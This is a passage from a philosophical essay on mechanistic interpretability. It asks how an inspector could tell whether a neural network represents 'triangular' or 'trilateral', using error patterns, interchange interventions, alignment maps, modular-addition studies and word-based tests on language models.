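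The sentences "there is a rabbit here" and "there is an undetached rabbit part here" are true on the same occasions, so no test that only labels occasions can separate them. But the two *terms* are true of different things, since a living rabbit's ear is an undetached rabbit part but not a rabbit. One rabbit also has many parts, so it would help to ask "Is that one gavagai or two?" Quine argued that the linguist can't ask this until she has decided which foreign words mean "one" and "same", and that she could make up for a different translation of "gavagai" by changing her translations of those words too.

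Even these questions would not help with triangles, because every triangular thing is also trilateral. Anyone who counts three triangular things has counted three trilateral things.

If the inspector labels whole pictures by whether they contain a triangle, she can't tell a representation of triangles from a representation of triangles' corners. She might separate the two representations by labelling regions of each picture instead, but the region labels will still be the same for "triangular" and "trilateral".

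### Mistakes, near misses and timing

A test can tell the two concepts apart only if it uses something besides correct labels, such as people's labelling mistakes. Suppose that two teams label the same 1,000 pictures, one by counting corners and the other by counting sides. In 30 of the pictures, the frame cuts off one corner of a triangle. The corner team says these are not triangles, but the side team can see part of every side and says they are. In another 30, an object hides one side of a triangle but none of its corners, so the corner team says these are triangles and the side team says they are not.

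There are now two labellings, so the proof no longer applies. If a network agrees with the corner team on 990 pictures and with the side team on 950, its mistakes are more like those of people counting corners. It might count corners itself or have learned from corner-counters' labels.

The inspector can also draw figures that nearly qualify. None of the four figures in the table is strictly triangular or trilateral, so the correct label is "no" under both concepts. They differ in which incomplete mechanism would wrongly accept them.

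| Figure | Corner counter | Side counter |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate corners, each with two short arms | accepts | rejects |
| Closed outline with three corners and curved sides | accepts | rejects |
| Closed outline with three straight sides and rounded corners | rejects | accepts |
| Three straight segments that do not quite meet | rejects | accepts |

The results of such a test can mislead. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) includes simple rules for naming shapes in images. After setting aside very elongated and nearly circular shapes, the program simplifies each outline to a polygon, keeping only the vertices it needs to stay close to the original. It labels the shape "Triangle" if three vertices remain. A triangle with slightly rounded corners should also get this label, because the simplified outline has a vertex where each corner would have been. An inspector who used the table to interpret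 this result would conclude that the program counts sides, but it counts vertices.

If a programmer changed that rule to count edges, no image would get a different label, because the simplified outline is always a closed polygon and so has as many edges as vertices. Before the program counts anything, the simplification removes the figures on which the two counts would differ, as the closure detector does in Sober's machine.

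Computing time is another possible clue, but to use it as evidence, the inspector needs a theory of how long each method should take. A system that checks corners one at a time might be slow with blunt corners, and one that follows sides might be slow with long sides. Many image networks, though, take the same number of steps for every input, and a faster chip would change the timing without changing the concept.

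### Whether different errors mean different concepts

Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown for signs of specific algorithms. But evidence of a different algorithm isn't necessarily evidence of a different concept. Suppose one birdwatcher recognises nightingales by their song and another by their plumage. They make different mistakes, because a recording fools the first and a painted decoy fools the second. Both still have the concept of a nightingale, and each will accept correction from the other.

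A defender of the two-concepts view could reply that birdwatchers know much more about nightingales than how they usually recognise one. They know that a nightingale is an animal and that an expert might correct them. A small network that sorts figures may have only its detector, and then it is hard to see what its concept could be apart from its way of recognising triangles.

The near misses raise a problem for this reply. Suppose the network always accepts triangles with rounded corners, and nothing in it would lead it to reject them. Then there is little reason to call this a mistake, because its concept applies to rounded triangles and so is neither "triangular" nor "trilateral". If accepting them is a mistake, something else must determine which figures the concept applies to, such as another part of the network or its training history. The mistake is then evidence of how the network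 recognises triangles, but whether that method is part of the concept remains open. So near-miss errors can be good evidence about mechanisms, but they don't show by themselves that there are two necessarily coextensive concepts.

### Models that name shapes but miscount their sides

Experiments on models that take both pictures and text suggest that a network might recognise triangles by neither their angles nor their sides, although we have mostly assumed so far that it uses one or the other.

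In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) tested 13 such models on 2,000 pictures of regular polygons with three to eight sides, in various colours, sizes and rotations. They asked what shape each picture showed and how many sides the shape had. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of shapes named correctly, followed by the percentage of sides counted correctly.

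| Model | Triangle | Hexagon | Heptagon | Octagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 100 / 99 | 94 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 26 / 99 |
| G-LLaVA | 93 / 12 | 55 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 9 |
| Molmo | 100 / 100 | 93 / 94 | 55 / 51 | 87 / 94 |
| GPT-4o | 99 / 100 | 68 / 78 | 92 / 58 | 49 / 71 |

G-LLaVA named 93% of the triangles correctly but gave the right number of sides for only 12%, so it probably did not name them by counting sides. LLaVA-Next never got the number of sides right for a hexagon and almost always got it right for an octagon, as would happen if it answered "eight" for every polygon with more than five sides.

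Even a perfect score on questions about how many sides a shape has is weak evidence that a model counts them, because it can recognise a triangle and recall that triangles have three sides. Rudman and colleagues gave each model's underlying language model only the names of the shapes, and it always gave the right number of sides. So they also drew shapes that the models were unlikely to have seen. GPT-4o scored between 84% and 89% on the sides of ordinary arrows, stars and plus signs, but all the models scored 0% on an arrow placed on top of a plus sign.

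When random letters marked the sides of a heptagon, GPT-4o counted the sides correctly 7% of the time if asked directly, and 93% of the time if the prompt told it to use the letters. So it could get the right number by a method it did not normally use.

The source of the failure is less clear. Rudman and colleagues mainly blame the *vision encoder*, the part of the model that turns a picture into activations for the language model. In LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, 99.1% of the 20 nearest neighbours of a triangle were also triangles, but only 41.1% of a heptagon's were heptagons. The encoder therefore does not separate heptagons well from similar shapes, but it may still represent the number of sides, because a probe can sometimes recover information that has little effect on which pictures are neighbours.

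*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found something like this in a smaller version of the same model. Probes on the encoder's activations could detect changes to the number of legs on an animal, but their accuracy fell to 49.71% as the information passed through the language model. For abstract figures, it fell less, to 65.52%. The paper concludes that memorised knowledge overrides what the encoder detected.

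These models are now old, and most studies of newer ones test related abilities rather than counting the sides of polygons. *SPHINX* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 76% at counting the shapes within larger figures, compared with 55.2% for people who had to count in their heads. In two of its errors, GPT-5 misread the picture, for example seeing five rows instead of four, and then reasoned correctly from the wrong number. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 was 95.9% accurate at saying whether a single shape belonged to a given class and 96.5% accurate at counting all the shapes in a scene, but only 72.0% accurate at counting just the shapes of that class. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had similarly found that models counted reliably when a picture contained one type of shape and often failed when it contained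 several.

In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number of dots and other objects in over 90% of the pictures in some image sets, but in only about half of those in another. So newer models count much better in some settings, but they may still not name a polygon by counting its sides.

A model can also describe a shape's parts correctly but name the whole wrongly. In *GIQ* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly described the faces of a dented solid but called it a cuboctahedron, which cannot have dents. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) gave models the source code for a drawing and asked how many shapes of each type it contained. To answer, the models had to group edges into shapes and identify their angles. They did far better when they could see the picture. Reading code is difficult for other reasons, but the result is some evidence that recognising shapes in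 pictures does not give a model a rule about edges and angles that it can use elsewhere.

Older research on image classifiers suggests that a network might instead use local features of an object's outline. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports tests on silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. The networks did nearly as well after a rearrangement that destroyed the overall shape but kept small pieces of the outline intact. Jagged edges made them do extremely badly, even though the overall shape remained. A follow-up, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, describes the same networks as having access to local features of a contour but apparently not to global shape.

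A network like that might classify a figure as a triangle because it contains certain short pieces of outline at certain slants, without detecting how many there are or whether they form a closed figure. *Transfer of Learning in the Convolutional Neural Networks on Classifying Geometric Shapes* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the slant of a line segment as a local feature and the presence of a hole as a global one. An inspector could test for this mechanism by cutting up a triangle's outline and scattering the pieces. If the network still classified the result as a triangle, she would have reason to doubt that it had either of our two concepts.

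Another network might respond only to real triangles but recognize them by their overall look, like the machine that compared wires with stored outlines. Rudman and colleagues did not have their models count corners, so their results cannot show whether any model treated corners differently from sides. If a network represents neither corners nor sides separately, "triangle" would describe what it represents better than "triangular" or "trilateral".

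## Testing the parts of a network's concept by intervention

An inspector can change a network's internal state while it is working, which may help her choose between "triangular" and "trilateral" when testing more figures cannot. Cutting the wire between the two detectors in Sober's machine had a similar effect. In a network, she can use an *interchange intervention*, which leaves the figure unchanged. She runs the network on one figure, the base, but replaces part of its internal state with the state it has on another figure, the source, and observes the output.

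### Two networks that agree on every figure

In a constructed example, network A takes a chain of line segments, open or closed, and computes two yes-or-no values, "closed" and "three angles". It outputs yes if both hold. Network B does the same with "closed" and "three sides". Both networks accept triangles and reject every other chain, so they give the same answer for every input.

The inspector's base is an open chain of four segments, which has three angles and four sides. Her source is a pentagon, a closed figure that both networks reject. She copies only the "closed" value from the pentagon into the run on the open chain. Both of network A's values are now yes, so it outputs yes. Network B's "three sides" value is still no, so it outputs no. If the base is instead an open chain of three segments, which has three sides and two angles, network A outputs no and network B outputs yes.

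| Base figure | "Three angles" in A | "Three sides" in B | Both outputs before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chain of four segments | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Open chain of three segments | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Closed chain of four segments | no | no | no | no | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The limit on label-based tests doesn't apply to labels for the ingredients. But the inspector needs open chains, because if the base and the source are both closed, the values in A match the values in B one for one, and every swap gives the same result in both.

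After the swap, A is in an ordinary state, with the same two values that it has on any triangle. But if a network computed all three variables, and we ran it on the open chain of four segments and switched "closed" to yes, it would have yes for "closed" and "three angles" but no for "three sides", a state that no figure could produce.

Such a network's output then depends on how it combines the three values. One network might require all three, while another might require any two. They would classify every chain the same way, since an open chain never has both three angles and three sides, and a closed chain has both or neither. But after the swap, the network that requires all three rejects both open chains, and the network that requires any two accepts both. Training on figures doesn't constrain what a network does in a state that no figure produces, so this difference could be an accident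 of the starting weights. The inspector should therefore not use it to choose between "triangular" and "trilateral", and should report that the network represents both ingredients.

### Whether there are parts to find

The test assumes that the network has separate parts for angles and sides and that the inspector has located them. If the network instead compares figures with stored outlines of triangles, she can swap only one value, the closeness of the best match. Copying that value from a triangle makes the network accept the base figure, and copying it from a pentagon makes the network reject it. Neither result shows whether the network responds to angles or to sides.

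If she knows that the network works like this, she can report "triangle". If she has only looked for parts and found none, she knows much less, because her search could have missed parts spread over many neurons.

An intervention can also find a part of a concept that has no effect on a network's answers. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of Jerry Fodor's conditions on concepts into tests for five vision networks. Their images fell into 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape, and a clean or fuzzy outline. When they removed one of these ingredients from a network's activations, a probe could still read the others, so the ingredients were separable. They also tested whether removing an ingredient disrupted the labels that should depend on it, and the networks failed this test. Lovering and Pavlick leave open whether the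 labels depend on the ingredients, because their method removed only one direction in the activations and the ingredient may have survived in another form. An inspector could likewise find a clear record of "three angles" in a network whose answers don't depend on it.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards for explaining a network's mechanism pick out a single explanation. They illustrate such an explanation with a network that recognises rectangles by detecting edges, then right angles, and then checking that there are four right angles. Their experiments used something simpler, the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Two of the formulas for it are

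$$(p \lor q) \land \lnot(p \land q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (p \land \lnot q) \lor (q \land \lnot p),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They have the same value for every $p$ and $q$, so they are cointensive, but only the formula on the left has "$p$ and $q$" as a part. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 XOR formulas of the depth that their network could implement.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and searched it exhaustively in two ways. In one search, they looked for *circuits*, which are subsets of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit, allowing any assignment that fitted the neurons' activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

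The other search began with two candidate formulas and looked for mappings between each formula's intermediate steps and the network's neurons. It scored the mappings by *interchange accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula, after excluding those that were just narrower versions of others.

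A neuron can support more than one reading. For example, a neuron that adds $p$ and $q$ has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "$p$ or $q$" if we count both 1 and 2 as yes, and "$p$ and $q$" if we count only 2 as yes. Its activations are the same either way, and other neurons may supply whatever a reading leaves out.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The researchers had expected a reduction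 because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity.

In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of them.

These numbers are too high as a measure of disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. An inspector choosing between angles and sides doesn't mind which neurons are involved. She should worry that two different formulas fitted one network perfectly. She might find that a network passes the test for "closed and three angles" and never discover that it would also have passed for "closed and three sides". XOR is an extreme case because it has only four combinations of inputs, whereas figures allow many more kinds of swap. Large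 language models have far more neurons than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it isn't obvious what to expect from them.

### When the alignment map does the work

In networks A and B we could read off each value directly. In a trained network the inspector needs an *alignment map*, a rule for which internal states count as which values of a variable. The simplest kind assigns each variable to particular neurons. A linear map can match a variable to a direction across many neurons, and a non-linear map can combine their activations in more complicated ways. To make a swap, she translates the states on the base and the source into the map's coordinates, exchanges the coordinates that stand for the variable, translates back, and lets the network finish.

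A permissive map can make network A pass as an implementation of B's algorithm. Suppose the inspector uses only chains of three or four segments. Such a chain has three sides exactly when A's two values agree.

| Figure | "Closed" in A | "Three angles" in A | Do the values agree? | Does it have three sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open chain of three segments | no | no | yes | yes |
| Open chain of four segments | no | yes | no | no |
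| Triangle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Closed chain of four segments | yes | no | no | no |

She can therefore adopt a map on which "three sides" means that A's two values agree. Now she runs A on the open chain of four segments and switches "closed" to yes. B's algorithm requires "three sides" to stay at no, so the two values must still disagree, and the map changes "three angles" to no. A then outputs no, as B would. When she switches "closed" to yes on the open chain of three segments, the values must still agree, so the map changes "three angles" to yes and A outputs yes, again as B would.

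Network A now has perfect interchange accuracy for an algorithm that counts sides, even though it has never counted one. The map did that work by changing "three angles" every time the inspector thought she was changing only "closed". A linear map couldn't do this, because no weighted sum of the two values, with a cut-off, tells us whether they agree. (Whether two values agree is the reverse of XOR.)

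Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar is possible very generally. If there are no limits on the alignment map, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task, with perfect interchange accuracy. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. Every layer has a different state for each input, so that no information about the input is lost.
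3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. If a layer's state still determines the input, a map can recover the input and calculate any variable from it. If every output is reachable, the map can also write back a state that produces the output the algorithm requires.

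Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find such maps. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task that involves completing a sentence about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. Non-linear maps also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, so the experiments go beyond what the theorem guarantees.

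In a separate task of comparing pairs of inputs, a flexible map scored over 80% on a small network with random weights. So a high score from such a map isn't by itself evidence that training gave a network the algorithm.

### Restricting the maps

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, but Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. In the language-model experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real performance much more closely than that of non-linear maps, and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this evidence suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. There is also evidence that some networks store some information non-linearly, so an inspector who allows only linear maps could miss a part that is there.

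She can also test a map on figures she didn't use to construct it. An open chain of five segments has four angles, so both of network A's values are "no". Because the values agree, our permissive map wrongly counts the chain as having three sides. No other map would fix this, because A is in the same state for open chains of three and five segments. This violates the assumption that every layer has a different state for each input. A large network usually keeps more information about its input than A does, so a sufficiently complicated map of a large network could learn the exception.

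The language-model experiments support testing on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. They say their theorem can be seen as a kind of overfitting. But their maps did generalise to other unseen examples, so passing one such test isn't conclusive. An inspector can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If accuracy is just as high, the inspector has learned nothing about what training produced.

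Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic about finding a single right answer. They hold that a network's internal computations amount to an explanation of its behaviour, and argue that this explanation is unique. On their account, a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, in addition to its outputs matching the network's. This sensible standard would rule out describing the network with stored outlines as a counter of angles. But comparing "three angles: yes" with a list of activations requires an alignment map, and the definition leaves open which maps are allowed.

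### Whether one explanation is enough

Perhaps the inspector doesn't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network's behavior. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also mention a dispute about a popular method of searching for linear maps. Critics said its interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control.

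The pragmatic view works well if two explanations agree about every change the inspector might make, but in our example they disagree. If she reads A as a counter of angles, she expects that changing "closed" alone will make it accept the open chain of four segments, and it does. If she reads A as a counter of sides, "changing 'closed'" means changing two values at once, and she gets the outputs she expects only if she always changes both. But further training may well change one value's influence without changing the other's. So even on pragmatic grounds, she has a reason to prefer the explanation whose parts can be changed separately.

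If we do want a unique explanation, choosing the simplest one won't always provide it. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the network's whole state and to justify leaving any component out. A still passes under the permissive map, because the map uses all of A's state, so this requirement must be combined with some limit on which maps are allowed.

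### One algorithm or two for modular addition

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about trained networks. *Modular addition* is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after ten is one. With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 possible sums, so we can show that two networks always agree by running them on every one.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways for a network to do it. Both begin by placing each number $n$ on a circle at an angle $wn$, where $w$ is a whole number of 59ths of a full turn. The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ and reads off the answer from the resulting point. The *pizza* algorithm takes the point halfway between them, which is

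$$\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\,\Big(\cos\!\big(w(a+b)/2\big),\ \sin\!\big(w(a+b)/2\big)\Big).$$

For any answer, all these halfway points lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the point. The clock algorithm needs to multiply coordinates, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easier for typical neurons to compute.

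Each algorithm gives every candidate answer $c$ a score and outputs the one with the highest:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on the circle, the point halfway between them is close to the centre, where all the slices meet, so the scores are hard to tell apart. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $w$.

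Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that differed in *attention*, the mechanism that mixes information from different positions in the input. One had fixed attention and the other learned it. They measured how independent the correct answer's score was of the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for fixed attention and 0.85 for learned attention. They then intervened by removing all but one of the circles. The accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to zero at certain gaps, as expected of the pizza algorithm, while the gap made no difference to the other network's accuracy. They concluded that the network with fixed attention used the pizza algorithm and the other used the clock. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed one step of the pizza algorithm by listing the network's outputs for every input, without working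 out how the neurons performed it.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons in a network narrows the answer down to a set of candidates that are close together on its own circle, and the groups together leave only one. They accept that the low-level circuits may be very different, and compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that carry out the same search, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

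Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and claim that the representations are the same too. They downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a group of neurons that used the same circle, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. In a network built to keep the two numbers side by side, the points formed a torus in four dimensions instead, so the method can detect differences. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

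This is strong evidence against the claim that the network with learned attention begins by adding angles. Both sets of measurements could still be correct, because Zhong and colleagues measured final scores and the later paper measured activations partway through the network. The number of algorithms also depends on how much detail we include, which is the problem of grain. We would count one if we said only that the answer is narrowed down on several circles, and two if we added that only the clock multiplies the coordinates. The account of this network was still in dispute two years later, even though the network only adds numbers and anyone can run it on every input, so an inspector should be cautious about a quick reading of something as complicated as a goal.

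### The same picture from different networks

The internal difference is easy to see in another case. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take the position of a point and output its colour. The picture a network draws shows its entire behaviour, because every input is a point in the picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, until it drew effectively the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method of making many small corrections.

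In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists through later ones, while in the trained network it doesn't appear until the output. Changing one weight at a time also had different effects. Some weights in the bred network controlled recognisable features, such as how wide the mouth opened or whether an eye winked, and the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that corresponded to no feature of a skull.

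The trained network might be just as orderly when viewed in the right coordinates, a concern that also motivates more flexible alignment maps. To address this, Kumar and colleagues looked at its activations along different axes and changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred network still produced meaningful variations, and the trained one did not. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a case where two representations are equivalent if we only observe them but differ when we intervene.

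An advantage of changing weights is that it requires no alignment map. The inspector changes a number and looks at the output, but she has to judge for herself whether the result is orderly. The paper shows selected examples, although its online database includes all of them. The evidence comes from a handful of pictures, and the idea that large models are similarly disordered inside is a hypothesis.

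We can apply the same method to networks A and B by reducing the influence of "closed" until it has no effect. Network A then accepts every chain with three angles, including open chains of four segments, and network B accepts every chain with three sides, including open chains of three segments. The interchange intervention produces the same pattern, but here it results from a change that further training could make. The inspector therefore learns something about what the networks could become, as well as how they work now.

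### A criterion for equivalent interpretations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to decide whether two networks work in the same way without first saying what that way is. They call a network an *implementation* of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes its mechanism. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if and only if they have the same implementations. If $I(M)$ is the set of implementations of the interpretation $M$, then

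$$M_1 \text{ and } M_2 \text{ are equivalent} \iff I(M_1) = I(M_2).$$

If we use only simple alignment maps, network A implements "closed and three angles" but not "closed and three sides". The two interpretations are therefore not equivalent, even though they give the same answer for every figure. That seems right, but it depends on which maps we allow and how detailed the interpretations are. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that allowing every map would bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. As for detail, if an interpretation covers only inputs and outputs, every network with those outputs implements it, and if it covers everything, perhaps only one network does. So the principle gives a clear answer only once we have chosen the maps and the level of detail on other grounds.

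*Congruity* is an approximate test, used because nobody can list every implementation. For each of two networks, the test creates variants by changing components that play no part in the behaviour. It then measures how well a linear map can translate one network's activations into another's. If the two networks work in the same way, a network should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network, so its own variant should be the closer match in about half of the comparisons. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if its own variants are always closer.

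They tried this on networks that determine whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Sorting and counting give the same answer for every list, so this resembles our problem with angles and sides, except that the networks only had to be at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same solution had high congruity. Different sorting solutions had an average congruity of 0.43, and sorting and counting solutions had a congruity of only 0.01. The test therefore distinguished sorting from counting and also registered partial similarity between different ways of sorting.

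It did fairly well on language models too. Earlier researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit to complete sentences about two people, and models in the Pythia family use another. Average congruity was 0.73 between models in one family and 0.92 between models in the other, but only 0.13 between models from different families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess at the reason.

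An inspector could build reference networks like A and B and see which one her network resembles. She would have to include open chains in the comparison, because A and B have identical values on closed figures. On open and closed chains of three and four segments, B's value for "three sides" depends on whether A's two values agree. A linear translation cannot capture that dependence, so the test could tell A and B apart.

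The test would be least informative for vague interpretations. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most the distance between the networks' representations plus a term that includes the spread of each interpretation's implementations. If very different networks all count as implementations, similar activations therefore establish little about whether the interpretations are similar. The inspector would also have to know which components she can change without affecting how her network works. To find out, she needs a circuit, but the small XOR network had 85.

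## Testing for a difference through words and inferences

An inspector can question a language model in English, which she can't do with a network that draws skulls. This gives her new evidence. Tests with pictures show no difference between the concepts, because a picture of a triangle is the same input whether she labels it "triangular" or "trilateral". Tests with words have the opposite problem. The two words are different inputs to a language model, so almost any such test will show some difference, even if both words express one concept.

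### A difference that comes too cheaply

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. "Triangular" and "trilateral" consist of different tokens, so they will usually produce different activations. But so will "gorse" and "furze", which most people would say express the same concept. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal pattern that carries information, from its *content*, which is what the information is about. Different words give the model different vehicles, and the inspector wants to know whether the contents differ too. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar question about names, such as whether models treat "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" as names for the same rugby team.

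A word's activations also depend on what else people use it to talk about. "Trilateral" often appears in news about talks between three governments. A model could treat the two words alike in geometry and still have very different activations for them, because only "trilateral" is also a word about diplomacy. Similar activations are also weak evidence of a single concept, since opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences and can have similar activations.

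### Concepts as roles in reasoning

The inspector can look instead at what the model does with the words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most theories of mental content appeal to information, to use, or to both. As we saw with Dretske's theory, information can't separate our pair. In theories based on use, what a state represents depends on what the system does with it. In one kind, *inferential-role* theories, a concept's content depends on the inferences a thinker makes with it.

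On this view, two concepts can have the same intension but different contents. Someone who learns that a figure is triangular can conclude at once that it has three angles, but needs a further step to conclude that it has three sides. For "trilateral" it is the other way round. Frege's test detects this difference because a thinker who accepts one sentence and doubts the other has inferred the first but not the second.

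It is hard to say which inferences count. If they all do, hardly any two people share a concept, because each draws some conclusion the other doesn't. If only the basic ones count, we need a way to identify them. A model that has read thousands of geometry lessons may infer three sides from three angles as readily as it infers three angles from "triangular". Chalmers says that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate, and this looks like such a case.

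### Frege's test as an experiment

The inspector could invent words to avoid the associations of real ones. She tells the model that a closed figure with straight sides is "dax" if it has seventeen angles and "wug" if it has seventeen sides. She also defines a third word, "fep", exactly as she defined "dax", so that she has a pair of synonyms. She then describes a closed figure by listing either the size of each angle or the length of each side, and asks whether one of the three words applies. She asks each question in a separate conversation so that one answer can't influence another.

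The table shows invented results for figures that do have seventeen angles and seventeen sides. (She would mix in other figures, so that a model couldn't do well by always saying yes.)

| What the description lists | Says yes to "dax" | Says yes to "fep" | Says yes to "wug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles | 90% | 88% | 70% |
| Sides | 72% | 71% | 91% |

If "wug" were simply an awkward word for the model, it would get fewer yeses in both rows. Instead it does worse than "dax" when the description lists angles and better when it lists sides. We can measure this by comparing the gaps in the two rows:

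$$(p_{\text{dax}} - p_{\text{wug}})_{\text{angles}} - (p_{\text{dax}} - p_{\text{wug}})_{\text{sides}} = 20 - (-19) = 39 \text{ points}.$$

For the synonyms "dax" and "fep", the same calculation gives 1 point. The inspector should also ask each question several times and in several wordings, to see how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. She could also give the descriptions in German, in case the model is only matching the word "angles" in the description to the same word in the definition.

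A strong model might answer every question correctly, and then the test would find no difference. The gap might also disappear if the model had time to reason step by step. That would fit what we found about agents whose choices differed until they proved the theorem. So a positive result would show that the two words play different roles in the model's reasoning under these conditions. Someone who follows Williamson could still say that the model has one content under two guises.

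The model must also understand both words, or a difference in its answers could come from not knowing the vocabulary. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Frege's view that anyone sufficiently familiar with a language can grasp the senses of its words. The inspector can check the model's understanding by first asking it for definitions and simple examples.

She should not ask whether *somebody* could believe that a figure is dax and doubt that it is wug. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) studies such sentences, including "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" and the same sentence with "Clark Kent". A model that treats those two sentences differently may know something about Lois Lane's beliefs, but its own concepts of Superman and Clark Kent could still be the same. Similarly, a model that uses one concept for both triangularity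 and trilaterality could still repeat what it has read about philosophers distinguishing them.

A more serious objection is that Frege's test is about rational thinkers, and a model that gives inconsistent answers may just be making mistakes. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) cites studies in which synonyms or small changes of wording affected how well models did, but adds that most such studies can't separate this effect from other factors, such as the model's knowledge or its ability to do multi-step reasoning. Chalmers suggests that when a model's verdict depends on the prompt, it makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. If so, the model has no settled acceptance or doubt for Frege's test to compare. The synonym control partly answers this objection, because random errors should affect "fep" as much as "wug". But it can't show that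 a rational thinker could also have the difference that remains.

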